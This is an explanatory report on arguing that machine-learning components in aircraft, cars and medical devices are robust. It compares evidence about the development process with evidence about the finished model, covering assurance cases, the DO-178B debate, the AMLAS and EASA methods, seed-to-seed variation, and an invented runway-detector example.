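# Justifying the robustness of machine-learning components: arguments from the development process and from the finished product

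## The two kinds of argument and the claim they must support

In engineering, robustness is the degree to which a component keeps meeting its requirements when its inputs vary, degrade or become unusual within its intended conditions of use. It is hard to judge from outside in a machine-learning component, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model may read road signs correctly in ten thousand clear photographs and then misread one in fog. A company that wants to use such a model in a car, an aircraft or a medical device therefore has to argue that the model is robust, and a regulator or independent assessor has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

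A process argument bases trust in a component on what its developers did, how competent they were, which tools they used, how they handled data and who reviewed the work. A product argument bases that trust on what somebody measured or proved about the finished component. Engineers debated the relative worth of the two long before machine learning was used in safety-critical equipment.

### Claim, argument and evidence

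An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment, so a case for a camera on a motorway does not cover the same camera on a mountain road. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a network of safety engineers, intends its guidance on assurance cases for any property that needs assurance, and robustness suits this form of argument well.

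Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, divides every certification scheme into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A committee that writes a standard presumably debates why the required evidence should be enough, but it generally does not record that argument. When a developer later submits the evidence and an assessor checks it against the standard, neither can tell from the standard whether the argument applies to the system being certified.

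An example from conventional software shows how the two kinds of argument differ. Suppose a control program must never deliver its output late. An engineer can calculate the program's worst-case execution time, the longest the code can take on its processor, and compare it with the deadline. The result is product evidence because it concerns the code itself. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly call it direct evidence in *Software Safety Arguments*. However, the engineer may have analysed last month's version or misunderstood the tool. Records of version control and staff competence address those doubts. These records are process evidence, which Weaver and colleagues call backing because it is meant to show that the direct evidence is sound. They argue that a bottom-level safety claim normally needs both direct evidence and backing.

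A process argument can also stand alone. For example, one could argue that software is fit to fly because its developers followed DO-178B, the 1992 aviation software standard that DO-178C has since replaced, at its strictest level. This argument includes no claims about execution time or any other property of the code.

### Activities and artefacts

Process arguments use evidence about the work developers did, and product arguments use evidence about the finished model. Developers can produce either kind of evidence while building robustness in or while checking for it afterwards, though people often take "process" to mean the building and "product" to mean the checking.

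Adversarial training, for example, feeds the model inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to resist such alterations. Certified training optimises a provable bound on the model's worst-case error, so that the finished model is easier to verify.

| | Evidence about an activity (process) | Evidence about the finished model (product) |
|---|---|---|
| **Building robustness in** | "We used adversarial training" | A bound proved on the final weights, after certified training made the proof feasible |
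| **Checking for robustness afterwards** | "An independent team tested the model under an approved plan" | The final model's measured error rate on images it never saw in training |

A model can be fragile even if its developers used adversarial training. The alterations to the training inputs may have been too mild, a bug may have switched them off halfway through, or the model may have learned to resist only that sort of alteration. A bound proved on the trained weights holds however those weights were produced, because the proof takes them as given. The training method explains why the developers managed to find a proof, but it is not one of the proof's premises.

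Testing is hard to classify as process or product evidence. A set of slides, *5 Criteria for Credibility*, lists "C was tested with full branch coverage" as process evidence, next to "S was built using IEC61508", a general safety standard. Rushby counts tests as product evidence. Both are defensible, because exercising every branch of the code is something the testers did, while giving the right answers on those inputs is something the component did. A reviewer in doubt can treat a statement as process evidence if it would still be true after the model was replaced with a worse one made in the same way.

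### The dispute over software certification

Certifiers turned to the development process because no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the very low failure rates that an airliner needs. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, three software engineers at McMaster University in Canada, add that the field never agreed on what to measure in a finished program, and that software lacks the continuity of physical things. A beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, but a program that handles ten inputs correctly may crash when given nine. Certifiers therefore collected layers of supporting evidence and hoped that together they would be enough.

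Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford argue in *On Software Certification* (2010) that relying on the development process was a mistake. A regulator tests a baby walker's safety by pushing it over and recording the force required, not by auditing the manufacturer's design reviews. Yet a pacemaker, they complain, must meet generic standards for the software process. They liken this to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. A good process gives confidence in its products as a group, but someone buying a pacemaker needs evidence about that particular device.

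The baby walker also shows how a product test can mislead. The early tests measured how easily a stationary walker tipped. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that these tests were useless for finding out whether a child would roll down an unprotected staircase. Regulators later added tests of moving walkers, and Canada eventually banned walkers altogether. A robustness score can mislead in the same way if the test behind it omits a hazard that the component will meet in use.

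The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also argues that nobody should declare software dependable because of the method that produced it. A sample from a production line reveals something about the other items because the line makes many copies of the same thing. Software teams rarely build the same thing twice, and even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed program. Some certification schemes imply that following their most demanding process yields fewer than one failure in a billion hours. The Council wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

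The committee had limited data. German and Mooney had compared aviation software certified to DO-178B's Level A, for failures that could be catastrophic, with software certified to Level B, the next level down. They found no discernible difference in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious and related to safety. But the two levels have nearly the same objectives. Rushby counts 66 for Level A and 65 for Level B, and the National Research Council itself identifies the main difference as one demanding form of test coverage. The comparison is therefore evidence against that one extra requirement, but it cannot show what the other 65 objectives are worth, since both groups had to meet them.

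In a second case, Microsoft's Windows 2000 went through a long and expensive security evaluation under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. Windows Server 2003, before anyone had evaluated it, suffered critical vulnerabilities in the field at about half the rate of Windows 2000. The committee rightly used the case to show that a certificate does not predict security. But Microsoft attributed the improvement to steps taken during development, such as threat modelling and automatic code analysis, so the process made a difference that the formal evaluation did not measure.

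Defenders of process standards point to aviation's safety record. Rushby noted in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. (Flight-control software later played a part in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.) Standards also draw on decades of experience and set a minimum quality for everyone's work, which a bespoke safety case lacks. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. But Rushby did not credit the standard itself for aviation's record, which other factors could also explain: aircraft change slowly, the industry investigates every accident, and the companies involved have long experience and a culture of safety. The National Research Council similarly suspected that much of the benefit of DO-178B comes from the culture that its strict requirements create. If so, a newcomer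 could follow the standard exactly and benefit less from it.

Nor can anyone settle the matter by counting failures. As Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, observes, safety-critical software has to be so good that late checks should find no faults and operation should show no failures, which leaves nothing to count. A theory has to link process evidence to failure rates first. Rushby's 2011 paper sketches one, building on work by Littlewood and others. Suppose that good process evidence raises the probability that a program is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Then

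P(software fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, given that it is imperfect)

On this reading, nuclear regulators assume imperfection by setting the first factor to 1, and they demand enough random testing to push the second below 1 in 1,000. Aviation instead sets the second factor to 1, so process evidence must support the whole claim. Rushby doubted that it does. Known incidents suggested an overall failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and the massive system testing of aircraft could plausibly account for a factor of 10⁻³. This leaves Level A with a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, which is useful but far short of one in a billion. The estimate takes shortcuts, as Rushby admits, but it is a rare attempt to quantify what process evidence contributes.

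Parnas, whose advice had led Canada's nuclear regulator to demand formal proofs of reactor shutdown software, attacked the other extreme, in which developers may design and code as they like and the certifier simply examines the product. Parnas (2011) called this approach "doomed to failure". A badly structured program cannot be inspected effectively, so certification has to begin with a well-documented design.

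Hardly anyone in the dispute wanted to abandon process. The National Research Council wanted a rigorous process to preserve the chain of evidence, for instance by showing that the software in the field is the software that was analysed. Wassyng and colleagues would keep an agreed set of documents for certifiers to examine. They also describe the Darlington nuclear station, the case on which Parnas advised. The station got its licence with the first proofs, which filled more than twenty large binders, but the regulator also ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. For the second version, the developers planned the whole process around producing the proofs, and licensing went remarkably smoothly. Certified training likewise arranges the work so that the finished product is easy to check.

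Work from the University of York explains how the two arguments fit together. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between a failure rate that a safety function must meet and evidence that its developers followed a good process. Process evidence supports trust in the outputs of the process, such as test results and proofs. A separate product argument must show why those outputs, if genuine, establish the safety function. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, therefore ask whether each item of evidence is appropriate to the claim and whether it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness depends on who produced the item, with what method and tools, how independently, and under what review. For example, an excellent test result is not trustworthy if the team tuned its model on the test images without saying so, while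 even a careful audit of coding style is not appropriate evidence for the claim.

Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, finds the same one-sidedness in practice. Some people base all their confidence on complying with standards, though the field has no consensus on them. Others base it on writing an assurance case and ignore the experience recorded in standards. Kelly calls it sensible to combine the two approaches. The only real disagreement left is over how much process evidence should count where product evidence is insufficient.

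### What changes when the component is learned

Both arguments were developed for software that people write. For a trained model, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data replace the written specification. Nobody can collect an example for every possible combination of inputs, so this specification is always incomplete. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Ordinary programs routinely violate this assumption, and trained models also do so often enough to matter.

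The process argument weakens here because a learned component's requirements can be traced only as far as its training data. In conventional development, an auditor can follow a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. A developer can trace the requirement "recognise runways with worn markings" to a folder of photographs of worn runways, but not to particular weights, because training adjusts the weights on all the examples together. The National Academies list requirements tracing among the traditional checks that may not be sufficient for learned components. They also describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An audit of the data could have found every bear and dog correctly labelled and still missed this problem.

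Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, is no more useful for neural networks. Rushby explains that the version DO-178B requires at Level A makes testing thorough, forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no requirement explains. These benefits depend on the program making its decisions at branches, as conventional programs do. A typical neural network runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph of an empty field can exercise nearly all of the code. Its decisions depend on the numbers in those calculations, which code coverage does not measure.

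Evidence from the finished product also has limits. Proving that a model detects cars would require a mathematical definition of what it means for an image to contain a car, and the National Academies see no clear way to write one. Engineers can test the model without that definition, but they must assume that the test images resemble those the model will process in use. They cannot check this assumption before deployment for kinds of objects that nobody has yet seen.

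The National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. If that is right, the probability of imperfection in Rushby's formula is 1 for a learned vision component. Its developers then cannot use the aviation approach, which relies on process evidence to argue that a component is probably perfect. They have to use the nuclear approach and measure how often the component fails.

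One advantage of training over programming is that a developer can run the same training procedure twenty times from different random starting points and see how much the resulting models differ. This allows a little of the production-line reasoning that the National Research Council found missing in software. The comparison provides evidence about the procedure, but the developer still needs separate evidence about the one model that ships.

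### Robust to what?

A claim that a model is robust must specify the change the model has to withstand, because a model can cope well with one kind of change and badly with another. Some changes are tiny and bounded, such as a slight alteration to each pixel, made either by chance or by an attacker looking for the worst combination. Others are natural degradations, such as fog, glare, dirt on the lens or a failing sensor. Another kind is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data that arrive in service. The National Academies trace it to gaps in the training data, to training on simulations, and to changes in how common the rare cases are, as when a hospital with different patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. Finally, new kinds of object can appear in a familiar setting.

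All of them can occur inside the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the component is meant to work. If a system designed for daytime runs at night, the fault lies in letting it run then. A separate detector can check for this, but if it is also a learned component, it will make mistakes too.

Researchers have a precise formula for resistance to small bounded changes. Take a model f, an input x such as one photograph, and the correct answer y for that photograph. The model is locally robust at x if

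for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = y

The double bars denote the distance between two images. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel; another is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The number ε is the maximum distance allowed. With the largest-change measure and ε = 2 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, the formula covers every image made by independently lightening or darkening each pixel of x by up to two steps. For a model that draws a box around an object, "correct" would mean that the box overlaps the true position by some agreed amount.

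The formula is exact, so it is a natural thing to try to prove, but it covers very little. It applies to one photograph at a time. Proving it for 1,000 photographs covers only 1,000 small neighbourhoods, and the picture from tomorrow's flight will almost certainly lie in none of them. Distance between pixel values is also a poor guide to what happens in front of a camera. Haze might lift a patch of dark grass from 60 to 120, which is thirty times the budget. A vibration that shifts the picture sideways by one pixel turns grass into white paint all along the runway's edge. A dead row of sensor cells affects few pixels but changes them completely, and a lorry parked on the tarmac moves the picture further still from the original. The formula requires nothing of the component in any of these cases. Most of what lies inside the neighbourhood is faint speckle that no camera would produce on its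 own. The National Academies call the classes of attack that such proofs cover "highly restrictive".

### Writing the claim

A useful robustness claim therefore has to state more than a distance. The National Research Council recommended stating the property, the degree of dependence on it, and the assumptions about the environment. The degree can differ between properties of one system. For example, a railway might tolerate a signal wrongly showing "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but wrongly showing "go" only once in 100 million hours.

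The property should describe the world, not just the component's output. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down and hit an embankment. It was reasonable to require that the ground-braking devices stay locked while the aircraft is in the air. The software inferred contact with the ground from weight on both main landing gears or, for some of the devices, from wheel speed. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway, and neither sign appeared. Hawkins and colleagues stress that the software met its specification exactly. Claiming that a model's boxes agree with the boxes that human annotators drew is the same mistake in machine learning. Annotators can be wrong, and an aircraft's safety depends on where objects actually are.

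From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a company has trained an advisory runway detector. A camera in the aircraft's nose feeds a neural network, which marks the runway on a cockpit display during the approach. "Advisory" means that the crew also have their instruments and the view through the window, so a miss deprives them of some help but does not by itself endanger the aircraft. The company claims, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses the runway in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches within its domain.

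| Part of the claim | What the company has to settle | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Where and when the component should work | Daytime approaches to paved runways, with visibility of at least 5 km |
| Set of perturbations | Which changes to the input the claim covers | Haze, low sun, rain on the lens, worn markings, camera noise up to a stated level |
| Metric | What to count | Approaches with a miss, meaning more than two seconds without a correct marking in the last 3 km |
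| Threshold | How much failure is tolerable | 1 approach in 1,000 |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make us | 95% |

The 95% confidence figure describes the checking procedure. If the true miss rate were above 1 in 1,000, the detector would pass the check at most one time in twenty. The figure does not mean that the detector works on 95% of approaches.

It also matters whether the evidence is counted in frames or approaches. A camera takes many similar pictures during one approach, so ten thousand frames from fifty approaches are evidence about only fifty approaches.

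The threshold determines how much the claim relies on each kind of argument. A company can measure a rate of one miss in a thousand, so product evidence can be the main support, with process evidence showing that the measurements are reliable. If the crew had depended on the detector alone, the tolerable rate would have been far lower, too low to measure by testing, and the old dispute about process would have applied in full.

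This claim limits misses but not false alarms, so a detector that marked every motorway as a runway could satisfy it. The company needs a second claim, with its own threshold, for false alarms. The overall miss rate can also hide a much higher rate in particular conditions. Suppose that low sun affects 1% of approaches and that the detector misses the runway in 5% of those. These misses make up half of the total permitted, and the claim still holds if the detector misses the runway in about 1 in 2,000 of the other approaches. A pilot who regularly flies west in the evening would meet a miss on one approach in twenty. If that is unacceptable, the company has to set a separate limit for low sun before it starts collecting test flights, so that it can plan enough of them at the right time of day.

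## Building the process argument, and how much it shows

Once the runway company has written its claim, it can plan the records that will support it. It has to do this before training starts, because it may be impossible to find out later who labelled an image or which test results the developers had already seen.

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a public method for organising this work. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the invented example of a camera system that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car.

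AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. At the end of each, the team fills in an argument pattern, a template of linked claims with blanks for the component's details and the documents that support each claim. If the team finds a problem at a later stage, it goes back to an earlier one.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In the first stage, scoping, safety engineers and developers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role. They then give the component its share of the system's safety requirements, without mentioning machine learning. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They end with a requirement to detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres. The argument's top claim is that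 the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment, and these documents specify both the requirements and the environment. The argument assumes that the requirements are the right ones, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption.

A human who can step in may justify a lighter requirement on the component, but Hawkins and colleagues want the team to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much. The runway detector's crew might look out of the window less once they are used to the display. The company should therefore check how much protection it gets from making the detector advisory.

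In the second stage, the team translates the safety requirements into quantities it can measure on a model. The stop-sign detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines misses, false alarms and errors of position. The robustness requirement is that it must keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. The team then uses experts or simulations to check the translation, and the results support the claim that the measurable requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements.

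Mistakes are easy to make here. Suppose the runway camera takes ten frames a second and the aircraft covers the last 3 km in 43 seconds. If the company copied the 95% figure from the stop-sign example, it would allow 21 wrong frames out of 430. If these came in a row, the display would lack a correct marking for 2.1 seconds, which is a miss by the company's own definition. A detector could therefore meet the requirement on every approach and still miss the runway each time. The company needs a limit on consecutive wrong frames, and the validation record should show that somebody looked for this kind of gap.

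The third stage covers data. The team writes requirements for relevance to the place of use, completeness over the listed conditions, accuracy of labels and measurements, and balance between classes. It then assembles development data for training, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data that the developers do not see. A log records where the data came from and what the team did to them, and a validation report compares the data with the requirements. These records support the claim that the data are good enough to develop and verify the model.

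In the stop-sign example, this checking finds several problems. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. Images of heavy rain are too rare, so the team adds synthetic ones, and the argument now depends on the assumption that artificial rain affects the model as real rain does. Completeness is also hard to achieve. The example lists six conditions with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include samples of every viable one.

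In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and choose one. A development log gives the reason for each choice of architecture, starting weights and settings. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS, complain that most machine-learning projects do not track their changes this way. They want the log to link each change to the problem that prompted it. For example, it might record that the developers added a technique because the model had begun to memorise its training images. The log and the internal test results support the claim that the development was adequate.

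In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a popular object detector, because it has already succeeded in autonomous driving. That success makes YOLO a sensible place to start, but it gives little reason to expect that the model will find a half-hidden sign in fog.

The fifth stage, verification, is independent of development and uses the withheld data, which deliberately include hard but realistic cases. The team can also attempt mathematical proofs, although Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that proof methods do not yet scale to many networks used in industry. The test results and proofs support the claim that the model meets each safety requirement. They are product evidence, so AMLAS is not purely a process method. The stage also produces process records, which show that the testers were independent and why their data were suitable.

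A dataset full of hard cases, such as low sun and worn paint, is good for finding the runway detector's weaknesses, but the detector will miss the runway more often on this dataset than in service. The company therefore cannot use it to determine whether the detector misses the runway in 1 approach in 1,000. For that, the company needs another withheld dataset in which conditions occur as often as pilots will meet them.

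The last stage is deployment. Engineers list their assumptions about the computer, the sensors, the software libraries and the conditions of use. They compare the real platform with the list and repeat the tests on that platform. The assumptions log, the platform report and the test results support the claim that the installed component still meets its requirements. Monitoring continues in service because the assumptions can fail later. In one application of AMLAS, to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed that the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not listed. This led to a review of the hazard analysis behind the first stage.

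Other teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts, sepsis treatment and emergency braking for pedestrians. These cases show that people can carry out the method. Paterson and colleagues report no comparison of failure rates with and without it, and they list basic questions as open, including how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out a similar sequence in its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet binding. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" to mean planned actions that show developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process.

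Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code down the left side and the tests that check each level up the right. EASA's version is a W because the team verifies the model twice. The team first works down through requirements, data preparation and training, then up by verifying the trained model. It then works down again by converting the trained model into an inference model, which runs on the aircraft's computer, and up by verifying that model. Near the end, the team also checks that its data and its verification work were complete.

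Four groups of EASA's objectives bear most directly on robustness.

| Subject | What EASA expects | Records for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and representativeness | Every item traceable to its source, correct labels, and coverage of the operational design domain in the right proportions | Airport, camera, date and weather for each approach, with counts for each level of haze, sun and rain |
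| Independent datasets | No data point shared between the test data and the data used in training | A list that assigns each whole approach, and preferably each airport, to one dataset |
| Training environment | Known hardware and software, qualified as far as the argument relies on them, and reproducible training | Library versions, settings and random seed, with the results of a repeat run |
| Behaviour on the target hardware | Proof or tests showing that conversion has not harmed properties chosen in advance | A frame-by-frame comparison of markings before and after conversion, with an agreed tolerance |

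Representativeness is probably the hardest of these to show. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes by parameters such as altitude or time of day, and counting the data points in each. Statistical tests can then compare the distribution of a property such as image brightness with the expected one. But EASA warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

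EASA also wants the team to evaluate performance over all pairs of operating parameters. In the stop-sign example, the six conditions give 183 pairs of values, far fewer than the 1,728 combinations of all six. However, testing only pairs could miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, rain on the lens and worn markings together.

EASA leaves developers to decide how to describe the domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a tabular language for this. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system and described the domain in more detail than earlier attempts. The extra detail gives a reviewer more to check, but it does not show that the list of conditions is complete.

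The rule about shared data points is too weak if a data point means a single frame. A model that memorised one frame will do well on the next frame of the same approach, so the runway company should divide its data by approach. Repeated use can also make a test set unreliable. EASA notes that developers may need a new test set if they correct the model after seeing it fail.

Conversion for the target hardware often involves quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. EASA treats any such change that affects behaviour as part of the learning process, so that verification covers it. Verification has to check more than the average score. If quantisation corrected the results for 50 frames and introduced errors in 50 others, the average would stay the same, even though the new errors might all be in frames with low sun.

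One objective comes close to turning the process argument into mathematics. EASA wants applicants to provide a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation. A classic version is

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Anyone can calculate the right-hand side without testing the finished model. Unfortunately, with 10 million images and a d of 1 million, the limit comes to about 55 percentage points. Getting it down to one point would take roughly 120 billion images. EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests calculating bounds from a large test set in the meantime. The formula also assumes that the data in service follow the same distribution as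 the training data, which is doubtful in many of the cases where robustness matters.

EASA also asks how much the result of training depends on random factors such as the starting weights. Experiments have shown that it can depend on them heavily.

### Same process, different models

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Developers who change only the seed follow the same process but get a different model.

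D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They tested the copies on held-out images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, then stress-tested them on severely damaged versions of those images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. They ran the same tests on 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that starts from weights learned on a much bigger collection. The BiT copies differed only in the random choices made in their final round of training.

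| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

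On ordinary images, the copies of each model scored almost the same. On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 scores varied about twenty times as much. If they followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be around eleven points apart. Scores on ordinary images were little help in predicting which copies would do well on damaged images, because the correlations between the two were weak and could easily have been zero. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

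D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere. The researchers found this in medical models too. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. The evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker. Its accuracy varied more within some skin types, but chance could explain most of this, and the researchers called the results exploratory.

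The development records for the 50 ResNet-50 copies would be identical except for one number, so a reviewer could not use them to identify the fragile ones. A sound process and a good held-out score therefore do not by themselves show that a model is robust.

Process evidence still has some value. On pixelated images, BiT averages 36 points more than ResNet-50, a far larger gap than any caused by changing the seed. Knowing how developers trained a model therefore gives a reviewer a fair idea of what to expect from models of that kind, but not of where one particular model falls within the spread. D'Amour and colleagues also used training processes that set no requirement for pixelated images. A team following AMLAS could have set one in the second stage and caught the worst copies in the fifth, but it would have used product evidence to catch them.

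The spread can be even wider for provable robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, again changing only the seed. For each of 100 test images, they ran a program that tries to prove the network locally robust within a small pixel budget. At one budget the program succeeded on 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% on the test set. In a second experiment, with ten networks trained to detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation in provable robustness was at most 12 points.

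A developer might train many networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Those proofs would remain valid, but that network might have no advantage on other images. Le and Cao checked this by splitting their 100 images in half. For the digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations above 0.96. For the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, although ten networks and 50 images per half are too few for a precise figure. It is safer to choose the network on one set of images and report its results on another.

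Le and Cao used ordinary training, so their results do not show how much the seed matters after certified training. But they are a reason to be wary of process arguments that rely on published techniques. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in provable robustness. The largest gain was under ten points, and none gave confidence intervals. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

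The runway company can run its own comparison of detectors trained with different seeds and report how much their miss rates differ in haze and low sun. If the rates differ a lot, the company has to rely almost entirely on tests of the detector it ships.

### Do process standards reduce faults?

Even for conventional software, where developers have followed process standards for decades, hardly anyone has measured the standards' effect. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a workshop they organised in 2014 to work out how to measure it. They describe reliance on an untested standard as an experiment in which developers build the software first and find out later whether it is safe. The experiment is also unplanned, because nobody collects the right data along the way.

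Graydon and Holloway, like Rushby, do not accept aviation's good safety record as proof that its standards work. They add that nobody has measured how closely compliance correlates with safety, which would be hard because standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others. A standard that suited older, simpler systems may also suit new ones less well.

It is not even clear what it means for a standard to "work". The workshop's participants suggested that a standard might limit the uncertainty in a safety claim, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. Testing each of these effects would require a different study. AMLAS, for example, could stop developers from tuning on test data even if nobody could say how much this lowered the failure rate.

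Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, looked for evidence on the aviation software standard 22 years after its publication and found no public figures for the defect rate that Level A achieves or for the value of any individual objective. The main exception was German and Mooney's comparison of Levels A and B. Their research on aircraft software did find differences between programming languages. C had consistently high anomaly rates, while SPARK, a version of Ada, consistently had about one anomaly per 250 lines. Perhaps some technical choices matter more than the level of certification, but developers did not choose their languages at random, so other differences between projects could explain the result.

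Daniels also cites a collection of computer-related incidents involving airliners. In most of them, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in some unforeseen situation. Daniels takes this as a sign that DO-178B is good at making software match its requirements. If so, that success is hard to repeat with a trained model, because training data are an incomplete substitute for detailed requirements.

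Experiments could provide better evidence. Daniels proposed having two teams verify existing open-source software to different levels of DO-178B and record how many defects they find for the effort spent. Rushby, with Littlewood and Strigini, also proposed experiments on whether following a standard justifies confidence that software is free of faults. Until there are results, the lack of better evidence is a problem for critics of the standards as well as defenders. Daniels warns that people who want to drop objectives to save money could unknowingly remove something that prevents accidents.

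### What tests of the finished model can miss

A stronger case for process evidence is that some faults, such as labelling errors, affect the model and its tests in the same way. At some airports, the pavement begins well before the point where aircraft may touch down. Suppose the company's labelling instructions do not specify which point counts as the near end of the runway, and its annotators choose the start of the pavement. The detector learns to do the same, and its score is excellent because the test labels contain the same error. The display then shows pilots the wrong place to land. A pilot who read the instructions or looked through a sample of labels could spot the mistake, but more testing with the same labels would not reveal it.

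Cleaning the data can have a similar effect. EASA's list of data errors includes those that people or tools introduce when they remove supposed outliers. An engineer might delete images in which the runway is barely visible, thinking the camera had malfunctioned. If the engineer does this before splitting the data into training and test sets, the hardest cases will be missing from both, and a reviewer could learn of them only from a log of the deletions.

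The origin of the data matters for the same reason. If all the images came from one camera or one simulator, a high score shows only that the detector works with that source. Leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the developers or the training data, can also produce a high score, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the detector learned to find runways or memorised the test approaches. Picardi and colleagues therefore have a separate assurance team collect the verification data and withhold them until the developers have produced their final model.

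Deliberate tampering is even harder to find. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some forms of it are undetectable by any practical examination of the finished model. EASA wants the data protected against corruption in storage, processing and transmission, and wants version control for the datasets and the tools that transform them. Version records help only if the tamperer cannot alter them.

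A fresh test, with new images and new annotators, would expose leakage and many labelling errors without any audit of the original process. But the reviewer would still need records of how the test was set up to confirm that the images were new and that the annotators had better instructions.

### Signs of a weak process argument

A process argument can be weak even when its documentation is complete. For each document, a reviewer can ask which failure the recorded work would have prevented, and whether the document would look different if that work had gone badly. Many documents that sound reassuring are tied to no clear failure and would look much the same either way.

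| Entry in the runway detector's file | Failure it might prevent | What would make it useful |
|---|---|---|
| "All annotators completed their training" | Outlines drawn around the wrong area | Two people's labels for the same 500 frames, their disagreements, and the changes to the instructions that followed |
| "The data cover the operational design domain" | Misses in low sun | The number of approaches at each sun angle, including the gaps that remain |
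| "The test team was independent" | Tuning on the test data | A log of who had access to the test data and how often anyone ran a model on them |
| "The architecture is widely used" | None stated | A comparison with other architectures in haze and low sun |

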